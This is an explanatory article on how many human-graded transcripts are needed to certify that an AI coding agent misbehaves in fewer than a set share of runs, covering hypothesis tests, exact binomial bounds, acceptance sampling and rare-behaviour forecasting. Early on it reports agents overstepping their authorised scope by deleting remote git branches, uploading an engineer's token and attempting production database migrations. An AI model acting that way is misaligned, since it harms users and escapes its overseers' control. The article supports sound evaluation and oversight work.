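# How many human-graded transcripts it takes to certify an AI system's behaviour

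## What a certificate about model behaviour claims

Certifying an AI system's behaviour means stating, with a known risk of error, that the system misbehaves in fewer than a set share of its runs. The evidence is a sample of recorded runs graded by people. Human grading is slow and expensive, particularly for agents that work through a task in many steps, so developers also run automated graders on the same records, which are cheap but make mistakes. The number of human grades a certificate needs depends on how strict the statement is, how far the system's true rate of misbehaviour is below the limit, how the evaluator drew the sample and how much information the automated grades add.

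NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document in September 2026 that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Some evaluations measure what a system is capable of, while others look for problematic behaviour. A certificate about failure rates is of the second kind. It can also be used in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. One form of safety case that *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists is the "threshold-based argument", in which the developer shows by formal analysis or statistical modelling that the remaining risk is acceptable.

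### A coding agent with 20,000 transcripts

Suppose a developer has kept 20,000 transcripts of a coding agent at work. A transcript is the full record of one run, whether a single answer or a long session of tool calls and commands. The developer wants to limit one behaviour, acting outside the authorised scope. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an internal log of real cases, in which its agents deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and attempted migrations on a production database. A transcript that shows the behaviour counts as a failure, and all others are acceptable.

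The failure rate is the probability that a transcript drawn at random from a stated population is a failure. Here the population is the 20,000 records and 50 of them are failures, so the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. The evaluator does not know this rate and wants to certify that it is "below 1%, with 95% confidence". The 1% threshold corresponds to 200 failures among the 20,000 records, so the certificate would be correct for this agent, which has 50.

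The developer also has a judge, a language model that scores every transcript automatically. It flags 400 of them as failures. If people graded all 20,000, they would find this:

| | Failures | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 19,590 | 19,600 |
| Total | 50 | 19,950 | 20,000 |

The judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, 40 out of 50 or 0.8. Its false positive rate is the share of acceptable transcripts that it wrongly flags, 360 out of 19,950 or about 1.8%. Even at this low rate, nine in ten flags are false alarms, because acceptable transcripts outnumber failures by 399 to one. An evaluator who only counted flags would report a failure rate of 2% and reject an agent whose true failure rate is a quarter of the threshold. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) criticise this habit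 of treating a judge's output as the truth. Reading only the flagged transcripts would not fix the estimate, because it would miss the ten real failures among the 19,600 transcripts that the judge passed.

### The certificate as a hypothesis test

Feng and colleagues set certification out as a test between two hypotheses. With the example's threshold they are:

- Null hypothesis: the failure rate is 1% or higher.
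- Alternative hypothesis: the failure rate is below 1%.

The evaluator assumes the null hypothesis and rejects it only if the graded sample would be improbable under it. The simplest rule of this kind is to draw 299 transcripts at random, have people grade them, and issue the certificate if none is a failure. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%, and one with a higher rate would pass less often.

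A certificate issued to an agent whose true rate is at or above the threshold is a false certificate (a Type I error). The confidence level is one minus the largest probability of a false certificate that the evaluator allows, so allowing 5% gives 95% confidence. Power is the probability that an agent whose true rate is below the threshold obtains the certificate. For the agent in the example, power is 0.9975²⁹⁹, or about 47%. The 299-transcript rule therefore limits false certificates, but it would refuse this agent slightly more often than it would certify it, even though the agent's true rate is below the threshold.

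The evaluator presumes failure because the opposite presumption would reward small samples. Suppose an evaluator presumed the agent safe until the sample showed otherwise, and graded only ten transcripts. An agent that failed in 5% of its runs, five times the threshold, would get through those ten without a failure 60% of the time and still be presumed safe. If the evaluator presumes failure, ten clean transcripts are not enough for a certificate, and whoever wants one has to pay for enough grading to support it. Medical researchers do the same in non-inferiority trials, where the null hypothesis is that the new treatment is unacceptably worse than the old one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recalls that early drug approvals took the absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety, and that failures such as thalidomide followed.

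After a false certificate, the developer may deploy an agent that oversteps its authority at least 100 times in every 10,000 runs, and users bear the damage. If a good agent fails to get its certificate, the developer loses time, pays for more grading and may look for a fault that doesn't exist, while users wait for a useful product. The test first limits the probability of a false certificate, whatever the sample size. The evaluator can then grade more transcripts to increase the test's power, which is the probability that a good agent gets its certificate.

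A procedure can withhold a certificate without finding that the system is unsafe. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, gives an example with 50 trials and a required pass rate of 85%. The lower confidence limit is 78.9%, and the verdict is "Inconclusive". *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the same idea for audits of dangerous multi-step tasks. A procedure is valid if its probability of ever certifying stays within the allowed error for every unsafe system, including the one hardest to catch. It may return "unresolved" for a safe system whose success rates are not all zero.

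### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes the procedure. If evaluators applied the 299-transcript rule to many agents that were all at or above the threshold, at most 5% of those agents would receive a certificate. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who designed their tests as rules of behaviour that limit how often errors occur in the long run.

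The probability that a certified agent's failure rate is below 1% depends on how common bad agents are among those tested, but most people read the 95% confidence level as that probability. Suppose 1,000 agents, each with a failure rate of either 1% or 0.25%, are tested under the same rule at 95% confidence. If half of them are at 1%, about 25 of those pass along with 237 of the good ones, so about one certificate in ten is false. If 900 are at 1%, about 45 bad and 47 good agents pass, and nearly half of the certificates are false. If only 100 are at 1%, about 1% of the certificates are false. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list this misreading among 25 common misinterpretations. They add that even the long-run 95% figure holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, including random sampling.

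Expertise does little to prevent misreadings. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to methodology instructors, and found misreadings in every group. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a 95% confidence interval, all of which the study counted as false. Around 2% rejected all six, and experience made practically no difference. This result probably overstates the confusion, because one of the six was the everyday phrase that we can be 95% confident the true value lies in the interval, and later researchers criticised the questionnaire's methodology.

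Lee (2026) argues in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)* that the strict reading, by which a finished interval either contains the true value or does not, is too restrictive. In Lee's view, the theory allows more probability statements after the data are in. This may well be right for an interval taken as one of a long series. But it does not support the popular reading of a certificate, because the evaluator issues certificates only when the sample looks good, and the share of false ones among them still depends on how many bad agents the evaluator tests.

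A Bayesian statement does give a probability that this agent's failure rate is below 1%, but it needs a prior distribution, meaning a statement of how probable the various failure rates were before anyone graded a transcript. In the two-rate example, 299 clean transcripts shift the odds towards 0.25% by a factor of about 9.5, so an evaluator who began at even odds ends up roughly 90% confident that the rate is 0.25%. According to Kaur, a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should demand a shift by a factor of 100, far more than the 299 transcripts provide. The prior is difficult to choose because evaluators seldom have a record of comparable agents to base it on.

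### Three questions about the same behaviour

An evaluator may want to know whether the agent oversteps its scope in fewer than 1% of runs, how often it does so, or whether it can do so at all. These questions require different numbers of grades and, to some extent, different ways of choosing which transcripts to read.

Checking whether the true rate is under a limit takes comparatively few grades when the rate is far below it. Several hundred are enough to tell 0.25% from 1% with reasonable power, and the evaluator does not need to know whether the rate is 0.2% or 0.4%.

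Measuring the rate takes far more grading. To estimate the example's 0.25% to within 0.1 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, people would have to grade about 6,500 of the 20,000 transcripts, by the usual normal approximation. Comparing two systems also takes more grading, for the same reason. Kaur calculates that showing a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts for each model at 80% power, whereas 299 prompts without a failure support a certificate at 1%. A test set can be large enough to certify either model but too small to show that the new one is better than the old one.

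One confirmed failure is enough to show that the behaviour can occur, but random sampling is a slow way to find one. At a true rate of 0.25%, an evaluator would read about 400 randomly drawn transcripts on average before finding a failure, compared with about ten if they read the judge's flagged transcripts in random order. No sample can show that the behaviour cannot occur. Even 1,000 randomly drawn transcripts would contain no failure about 8% of the time at that same rate. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) likewise states that a long enough run without the event can support the claim that its rate is below a stated tolerance, but that an observed rate of zero does not prove a true rate of zero. The warning is an old one in medicine, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling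 design* (2026) credits its classic statement to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983.

### Choices to fix before grading starts

The error guarantee covers a rule that the evaluator wrote down in advance. Suppose the 299 transcripts contain one failure, and the evaluator draws a fresh 299 and certifies on those. An agent at exactly 1% now has two chances to slip through, and the risk of a false certificate rises from 5% to nearly 10%. Deciding afterwards that the one failure was "borderline" does similar harm and is harder to detect. Kaur accordingly wants evaluators to register their harm categories, sampling plan and decision criteria publicly before any decision about release. Five things need settling:

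- The population. A certificate can cover the 20,000 recorded runs or the process that generates such runs. NIST, the US standards institute, asks evaluators to define explicitly which accuracy they measure, and its publication AI 800-3, as ExecutiveGov describes it, separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on a wider population of similar ones. Grading all 20,000 transcripts would give the recorded failure rate exactly. For the process behind them it would still leave a range of about 0.19% to 0.33%, and future deployment adds the further assumption that the agent behaves there as it did in the records.

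- The definition of failure, including the unit that people grade. Graders need to know, for instance, whether an attempt that a permission check blocked counts as acting outside the scope. Kaur gives an example of what an unclear unit does. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. The card supports a rate per prompt of 1.2%. Nobody can work out the rate per response from it, and users receive responses.

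- The threshold. It should follow from the harm that a failure does and the number of runs expected, since 1% of a million runs is 10,000 failures. Tightening it to 0.1% raises the 299 clean transcripts to about 3,000.

- The confidence level. Greenland and colleagues call the 95% criterion arbitrary, and an evaluator who dreads a false certificate can ask for 99%, at the price of 459 clean transcripts in place of 299.

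- The power, together with the failure rate at which the evaluator wants it. An agent with 180 failures in 20,000, a rate of 0.9%, is also below the threshold, but it would pass the 299-transcript rule only about 7% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies trained by trial and error in simulation, reports the same pattern: about 45 failure-free episodes certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, and the number needed climbs rapidly as the observed rate approaches the limit. A developer who expects to land just under the threshold should budget for many more grades, or improve the agent first.

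## How many transcripts are needed when humans grade every one

The number of transcripts needed is easiest to calculate when people grade every sampled transcript correctly and the evaluator draws the transcripts independently at random. In practice, graders make mistakes and runs of similar tasks tend to fail together, so an evaluator should treat the resulting counts as minimums.

### The zero-failure rule

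If an agent fails in a share t of its runs, one randomly drawn transcript is acceptable with probability 1 − t, and n independent draws are all acceptable with probability (1 − t)ⁿ. An evaluator who certifies only after a clean sample therefore needs the smallest whole number n that satisfies

(1 − t)ⁿ ≤ α

where t is the threshold and α is the largest allowed probability of a false certificate. Agents above the threshold pass less often, so the same n covers them too.

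Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − t). For small t, ln(1 − t) is close to −t, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the smallest n is about 3 / t at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Threshold | Clean transcripts for 95% confidence | Clean transcripts for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
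| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% cuts the risk of a false certificate to a fifth and takes only about 50% more grades, while lowering the threshold to a tenth takes ten times as many.

The formula assumes an endless supply of transcripts, which suits a certificate about the process that generates the runs. If the certificate covers only the 20,000 records, each graded transcript leaves fewer unread ones that could contain failures. The exact calculation then uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, and gives 296 transcripts instead of 299. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) apply industrial inspection methods to human-annotated datasets in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*. They mention a rule of thumb that the simpler formula is adequate when the sample is under a tenth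 of the batch. At a 0.1% threshold the sample is more than a tenth of the batch, and the exact count is about 2,780 instead of 2,995.

### Allowing a few failures

The zero-failure rule withholds the certificate after a single failure, however large the sample. A more flexible rule asks which failure rates are still plausible once the grades are in. Clopper and Pearson published the standard answer in 1934, the exact binomial bound. After k failures in n transcripts, the upper bound is the rate u at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly α. For one failure, u solves

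(1 − u)ⁿ + n·u·(1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹ = α

The evaluator rules out any rate higher than u because it would make a result this good even less probable. With zero failures, the equation simplifies to (1 − u)ⁿ = α, which is the zero-failure rule again. A sample of 299 transcripts with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.997%, just under the threshold, and one failure among the 299 raises the bound to about 1.58%.

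A certificate needs only this upper bound, so the whole 5% chance of error can go on that side. Statistical software usually defaults to a two-sided 95% interval, which puts 2.5% on each side. An evaluator who compares the upper end of that interval with the threshold is in effect requiring 97.5% confidence, which takes 368 clean transcripts instead of 299.

To plan a sample, the evaluator chooses how many failures to allow, then finds the smallest sample size n that keeps the risk of a false certificate at 5% or less. At a 1% threshold, the evaluator needs 473 transcripts if one failure is allowed and 628 if two are. The plans in the following table all limit false certificates equally well, but they differ in how often they certify a good agent.

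| Failures allowed | Transcripts | Power at a true rate of 0.1% | Power at 0.25% | Power at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 47% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 67% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 79% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 87% | 46% |
| 4 | 913 | over 99% | 92% | 52% |

Power comes from the same binomial formula, with the agent's true failure rate in place of the threshold. For the coding agent in the example, the probability of no failures in 473 transcripts is 0.9975⁴⁷³, or 0.306. The probability of exactly one is 473 × 0.0025 × 0.9975⁴⁷², or 0.363. With one failure allowed, the power is the sum of the two, or 67%.

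The smallest sample is often a poor choice because the result depends too much on luck. In 299 transcripts, an agent at the threshold fails three times on average and the agent in the example fails 0.75 times, so their ranges of likely counts overlap heavily. In 913 transcripts, the averages are 9.1 and 2.3, which makes the two agents much easier to tell apart.

Starting with a small sample and planning a second attempt if certification is refused doesn't help either. To keep the total risk at 5%, the evaluator could allow 2.5% in each attempt, but each would then require 368 transcripts with no failures. The agent in the example passes at least one of the two attempts 64% of the time, and the evaluator may have to grade as many as 736 transcripts. A single sample of 628 with two failures allowed certifies the same agent 79% of the time. Procedures designed for stopping early can do better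 than either, but they need their own error calculation.

The number of transcripts worth grading depends on how far the agent's failure rate is below the threshold. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs passes the 299-transcript rule 97% of the time, so a larger sample would add little. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time is also well within the threshold, but its odds of passing with 913 graded transcripts are barely better than even. To have about an 80% chance of certifying it, the evaluator would need roughly 1,940 transcripts, with up to twelve failures allowed. A developer therefore needs a rough estimate of the agent's true failure rate before choosing a plan, perhaps from an earlier version or from a pilot sample excluded from the final count.

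### Certifying a low rate compared with measuring it

An evaluator who wants to publish the failure rate itself, correct to within some margin ε, needs far more grades. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works whatever the true rate is. For n independent grades, each scored 0 or 1,

P(|observed rate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to the allowed error δ and solving for n gives n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). At 95% confidence, a margin ε of one percentage point takes 18,445 transcripts and a margin of half a point takes 73,778, four times as many, because n grows as 1/ε². For a certificate with threshold t, n grows as 1/t, so halving the threshold from 1% to 0.5% only doubles the number of clean transcripts needed, from 299 to 598.

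Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) treat the two tasks together in *Cer-Eval*, a framework for evaluating language models with as few test items as possible. They regard a decision about a threshold as an estimate whose margin, ε, is the distance between the true rate and the threshold. They prove that, if one assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1, no procedure can in general avoid needing a number of items that grows as about 1/ε², apart from slowly growing logarithmic terms.

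A 1% certificate is more practical than that result suggests, because grades vary little when failures are rare. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't take this into account. Even with no failures in the sample, an evaluator using its one-sided form would need 14,979 transcripts, fifty times as many as under the zero-failure rule. The inequality has to hold even for an agent that fails in half its runs, where the variance of a single grade peaks at 0.25. At a failure rate of 0.25%, the variance is about 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, and the exact binomial bound reflects this. That bound doesn't contradict the theorem in *Cer-Eval*, which covers all models and tasks, including those with high variance. Wang and colleagues reduce their own sample sizes by switching to an inequality that uses the variance.

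A low variance also reduces the number of grades needed for measurement, but halving the margin ε still quadruples that number. Estimating the example's 0.25% rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 9,600 grades if the estimate is to cover the process that produced the records and not just the 20,000 records themselves. A margin of 0.05 points takes about 38,000 grades, nearly twice the number of transcripts the developer has.

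### Why the textbook interval breaks down

Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, which assumes that the observed rate follows a normal distribution around the true one:

p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed failure rate. If the sample contains no failures, p̂ and the square root are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% whatever the sample size. After ten clean transcripts, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 25.9%, but this interval puts it at 0%, which would mean that the agent never fails.

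The formula also misleads when the sample contains a failure. With one failure among 299 transcripts, the one-sided version of the normal bound is 0.88%, so an evaluator who relied on it would certify the agent as failing less than 1% of the time. But an agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1% produces at most one failure in 20% of such samples, so the risk of a false certificate would be 20% when the evaluator believed it was 5%.

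Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to test how often different kinds of interval contain the true success rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, from which the normal interval derives.) They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and repeated this five times. At 100 items, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller datasets. Bootstrap intervals, which an analyst builds by resampling the observed data thousands of times, also fell short of their nominal coverage.

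The 2.5-point gap understates the problem for rare failures, because it is an average over all possible rates, and only one in a hundred of the simulated rates would be under 1%. The normal interval does worst when the failure rate is near zero. For the agent in the example and a sample of 299, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate of 0.25% only about 53% of the time, because the interval collapses to zero whenever the sample contains no failures. Bootstrapping fails in the same way, because resampling 299 acceptable transcripts can never produce a failure.

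Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which is an approximation, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, because they consider the exact Clopper–Pearson interval too wide in practice. That is sound advice for ordinary benchmark scores, but a certificate has to limit the risk of passing an agent exactly at the threshold, and an interval that is accurate on average across many rates does not guarantee that. The one-sided Wilson bound requires 268 clean transcripts, and an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass that test 6.8% of the time. The uniform prior requires 298, practically the same as the exact method. Klie and colleagues prefer the exact interval for a similar reason, arguing that a sample slightly too large is better than one too small.

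Many published evaluations report no uncertainty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of over 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. The article also warns against using bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, and its accompanying software does not compute statistics for fewer than 15.

### Acceptance sampling

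Decades ago, the US military faced much the same decision when it took delivery of equipment. It could not inspect every item, so inspectors examined a sample and accepted or rejected the whole batch. This method, called acceptance sampling, does not try to estimate the defect rate. Klie and colleagues propose it for checking annotated datasets, and the same mathematics applies to transcripts.

The inspector chooses two defect rates, one clearly acceptable and one clearly unacceptable, and a risk for each. The producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a batch at the acceptable rate, and the consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a batch at the unacceptable rate. In certification, the consumer's risk is the probability of a false certificate, and the producer's risk is one minus the power.

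Suppose the evaluator in the example wants at most a 5% risk of certifying an agent at 1% and at least 80% power for an agent at 0.25%. A larger sample with the same number of allowed failures is harder for both agents to pass, so the first requirement sets a minimum sample size and the second a maximum. The evaluator starts with no failures allowed and adds one at a time until the minimum no longer exceeds the maximum:

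| Failures allowed | Minimum size to keep the false-certificate risk at 5% | Maximum size to keep power at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 89 |
| 1 | 473 | 329 |
| 2 | 628 | 614 |
| 3 | 773 | 919 |

With three failures allowed, any sample of 773 to 919 transcripts meets both requirements, and the evaluator uses 773. Neither requirement covers agents with failure rates between 0.25% and 1%, a range that inspectors call the indifference zone. For example, an agent with a 0.5% failure rate has a 46% chance of passing.

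Inspectors can also work in stages. In a double sampling plan, they examine one sample and draw a second only if the first result is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. In a sequential plan, they decide after every item whether to stop. Klie and colleagues report that acceptance sampling can require up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval, while giving the same statistical guarantees.

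Most of that saving comes from stopping early. Klie and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated inspections on each of two datasets whose errors earlier researchers had counted. In CoNLL 2003, a dataset for recognising names in text, 6.4% of sentences contain an annotation error. The acceptable rate is 2% and the unacceptable rate 5%. A confidence interval with a margin of two points takes between 288 and 443 inspections, depending on the error rate the planner assumes. A plan with a fixed sample size takes 278, and a sequential plan with a cap on its length takes 98 on average. On IMDB, a sentiment dataset with an error rate of 2%, the interval takes between 260 and 501 inspections. The fixed plan takes 305, which saves nothing if the planner assumed the lower rate, and the sequential plan takes 155.

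The size of the saving also depends on how precisely the alternative would measure the rate. In the coding example, the fixed plan of 773 transcripts takes less than a tenth of the grading needed to measure the rate to within 0.1 points. The saving would be much smaller if the rate were measured less precisely.

### Where counting becomes infeasible

For a threshold of one in a million, the rule of three requires about three million transcripts without a failure. If each took ten minutes to grade, grading them would take one person about 250 working years. If the developer in the example had people grade all 20,000 transcripts and they found no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for future runs would be about 0.015%, or one in 6,700. An agent with that rate would fail three times on average in its next 20,000 runs.

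Engineers reached this limit with aircraft software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They consider this reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But it is hard to show that a system meets the requirement.

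In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) start from the formula behind the zero-failure rule and calculate how long it would take to demonstrate reliability by testing. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight corresponds to about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Observing one failure would take more than a million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000 units, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

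They also examine three ways round the problem. One is to test faster than real time, which in principle works for slow systems. But the tester must also check each answer, and that often takes longer than running the program. People who evaluate AI have the same difficulty, because a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent in parallel while people read the transcripts one by one.

Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

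The remaining way is redundancy. If three independently written programs vote on each output, and each fails once in a million executions, multiplying the probabilities gives a system failure rate of about three in a trillion. This calculation is valid only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli point to an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would allow. Joint failures can also make the calculation wrong even when they are too rare to observe. If they occurred at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a century of testing would probably not reveal one, yet the system would be hundreds of times less reliable than calculated. An AI evaluator who multiplies an agent's failure rate by a separate monitor's miss rate also assumes independence, unless the miss rate was measured on that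 agent's own failures.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian argument. Suppose an observer starts with no useful belief about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failure. In their model, the probability that it survives another t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). The program therefore has only even odds of running that long again without failure, so even odds of surviving a billion hours require a billion clean hours of testing. If we count runs instead of hours, 20,000 clean transcripts give even odds of no failure in the next 20,000 runs. Being 95% sure of no failure in those runs would take 380,000 clean transcripts.

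A Bayesian can start from a stronger belief, but something has to justify it. Littlewood and Strigini consider several candidates and find each of them weak:

- The development method may have a good record. After ten successes in ten projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of success in the next project at 11 in 12, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product is not reliable enough.

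- A mathematical proof can show that a design meets its specification, but it applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may not match reality.

- Several kinds of evidence together do raise confidence, though in their analysis not by nearly enough. An observer who needs a median of a million hours to failure and can test for only a thousand must in effect believe in the million hours beforehand.

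Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can argue about the details of the "ignorant" starting belief, but they reply that no such detail will close a gap of several orders of magnitude, and that classical methods generally agree with theirs to within a factor of ten. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* recounts that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing but includes the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

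### Extrapolating from near misses

A grade of "acceptable" doesn't show how close a run came to failing. If evaluators could measure that closeness, they might be able to estimate how probable failures are at a larger scale, even from a sample with no failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) develop a method of this kind in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They find the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability, by running the query many times or reading the relevant probabilities directly from the model. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request 99 times and comply the hundredth time.

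The forecast uses only the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives conditions under which the top end of such a distribution takes a simple form. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

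ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst query among n in deployment, they set S(ψ) equal to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back into a probability.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries per substance. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones. They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, and again had smaller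 errors than the simpler method on individual questions.

The extrapolation relies on assumptions in place of the missing data. It assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which would be false if users adapted their requests to the model's answers. It also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the observed scores, which Jones and colleagues could check only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here, because a trend that fits at moderate failure rates may not hold at rates nobody has observed.

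The method reduces the number of queries needed, but not the number of answers that must be graded. In the experiment closest to real use, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a certain keyword. That produced at least a million answers, far too many for people to read. For the coding agent, a keyword search can't determine whether the agent exceeded its scope, so an evaluator would have to rerun each task many times and judge each run.

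A developer can use a forecast of this kind to see which tasks come closest to failure and whether a larger deployment is likely to produce one. The forecast can't yet replace the three million clean transcripts in a certificate. Such forecasts depend on ten data points, often miss by a factor of ten or more, and include no estimate of their uncertainty, so an evaluator could not state the probability of a false certificate.

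## Drawing the sample and counting independent transcripts

299 clean transcripts are enough for a 1% threshold only if each one is drawn independently and at random from the population the certificate covers. Evaluators most often break this condition by leaving part of that population out of the sample, or by counting repeated runs of one task as if they were runs of different tasks.

### Making the draw

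A random sample starts from a sampling frame, a complete list of the transcripts in the population. For the coding agent, this is an index of all 20,000 records, including runs that crashed or timed out. The evaluator numbers the records, uses a random number generator to pick 299 different numbers, and saves the list and the generator's seed before anyone opens a transcript. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, drew 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES, a test of document retrieval, and published their seed so others could repeat the draw. The newest 299 transcripts can't replace a random sample, because failures may have become more or less common over time. An evaluator can give some transcripts a higher chance of selection, but only if they know the chances and correct for them in the analysis.

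People then have to grade every transcript drawn, including those that are awkward to grade. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 records are very long sessions, and graders who draw one replace it with a shorter one. An agent at the 1% threshold has 200 failures. If half of them are in the long sessions, the graders are sampling from 19,000 records with 100 failures, a rate of 0.53%. This agent would pass about one time in five instead of one in twenty.

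If a log is too corrupted to grade, the cautious choice is to count it as a failure. Mustahsan and colleagues similarly scored runs that exceeded their two-minute limit as wrong answers. An evaluator who expects a few ungradable logs should choose a plan that allows some failures, or exclude those logs from the population in advance and say so in the certificate.

Filtering runs by outcome is riskier. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents on four scientific tasks and analysed the variance in scores among "genuine attempts", meaning completed runs that scored clearly above a trivial answer. That filter suits a study of how well agents do when they engage with a task. In a certificate, it could remove the runs where the agent strayed from the task, which may be the ones where it exceeded its scope.

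### What each source of transcripts describes

Deployment logs record what users asked the agent to do while logging was on. These requests are usually the population people care about, but the logs may have gaps if some customers opted out, and future use may differ.

Simulated scenarios represent whatever mix of tasks the developer wrote or generated, and that mix can be defined very precisely. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, tested coding agents on repositories that they had rewritten without changing what the programs do, for example by renaming variables or adding dead code. Their software chose the rewrites and the files at random, regardless of how the agents performed. A failure rate over such scenarios is well defined and reproducible, even if few real repositories look like the rewritten ones.

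Red-team transcripts come from people or programs trying to make the agent fail. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* distinguishes this probing of malicious use from field testing, which examines a system in realistic scenarios with human users. Attackers use what they learn from each attempt to choose the next, so their attempts are not independent, and the agent's failure rate depends on their skill and patience. Mahmud and colleagues point out that an adversary guided by feedback would do more damage than their random sampler. If 299 attacks fail, the evaluator has learned something about those attackers but cannot conclude that attacks in general succeed less than 1% of the time. Pooling the attacks with deployment logs doesn't help, because the combined rate describes a mix of cases that doesn't occur in practice.

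### The records or the system that produced them

A certificate about the 20,000 records needs 296 clean transcripts, three fewer than one about the agent. If N records contain K failures, a random sample of n records misses them all with probability

C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The evaluator needs the smallest n that brings this probability to 5% or less when K is 1% of N, and the saving is larger for shorter lists. With 2,000 records, 277 clean transcripts are enough, and with 300 records, 189 are. A certificate about the system needs 299 in every case, because the system can go on producing runs after the list ends.

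The NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates these two quantities for benchmarks. It also proposes a statistical model in which each question has its own difficulty. According to NIST's overview, this model gives an estimate only for the wider population of questions.

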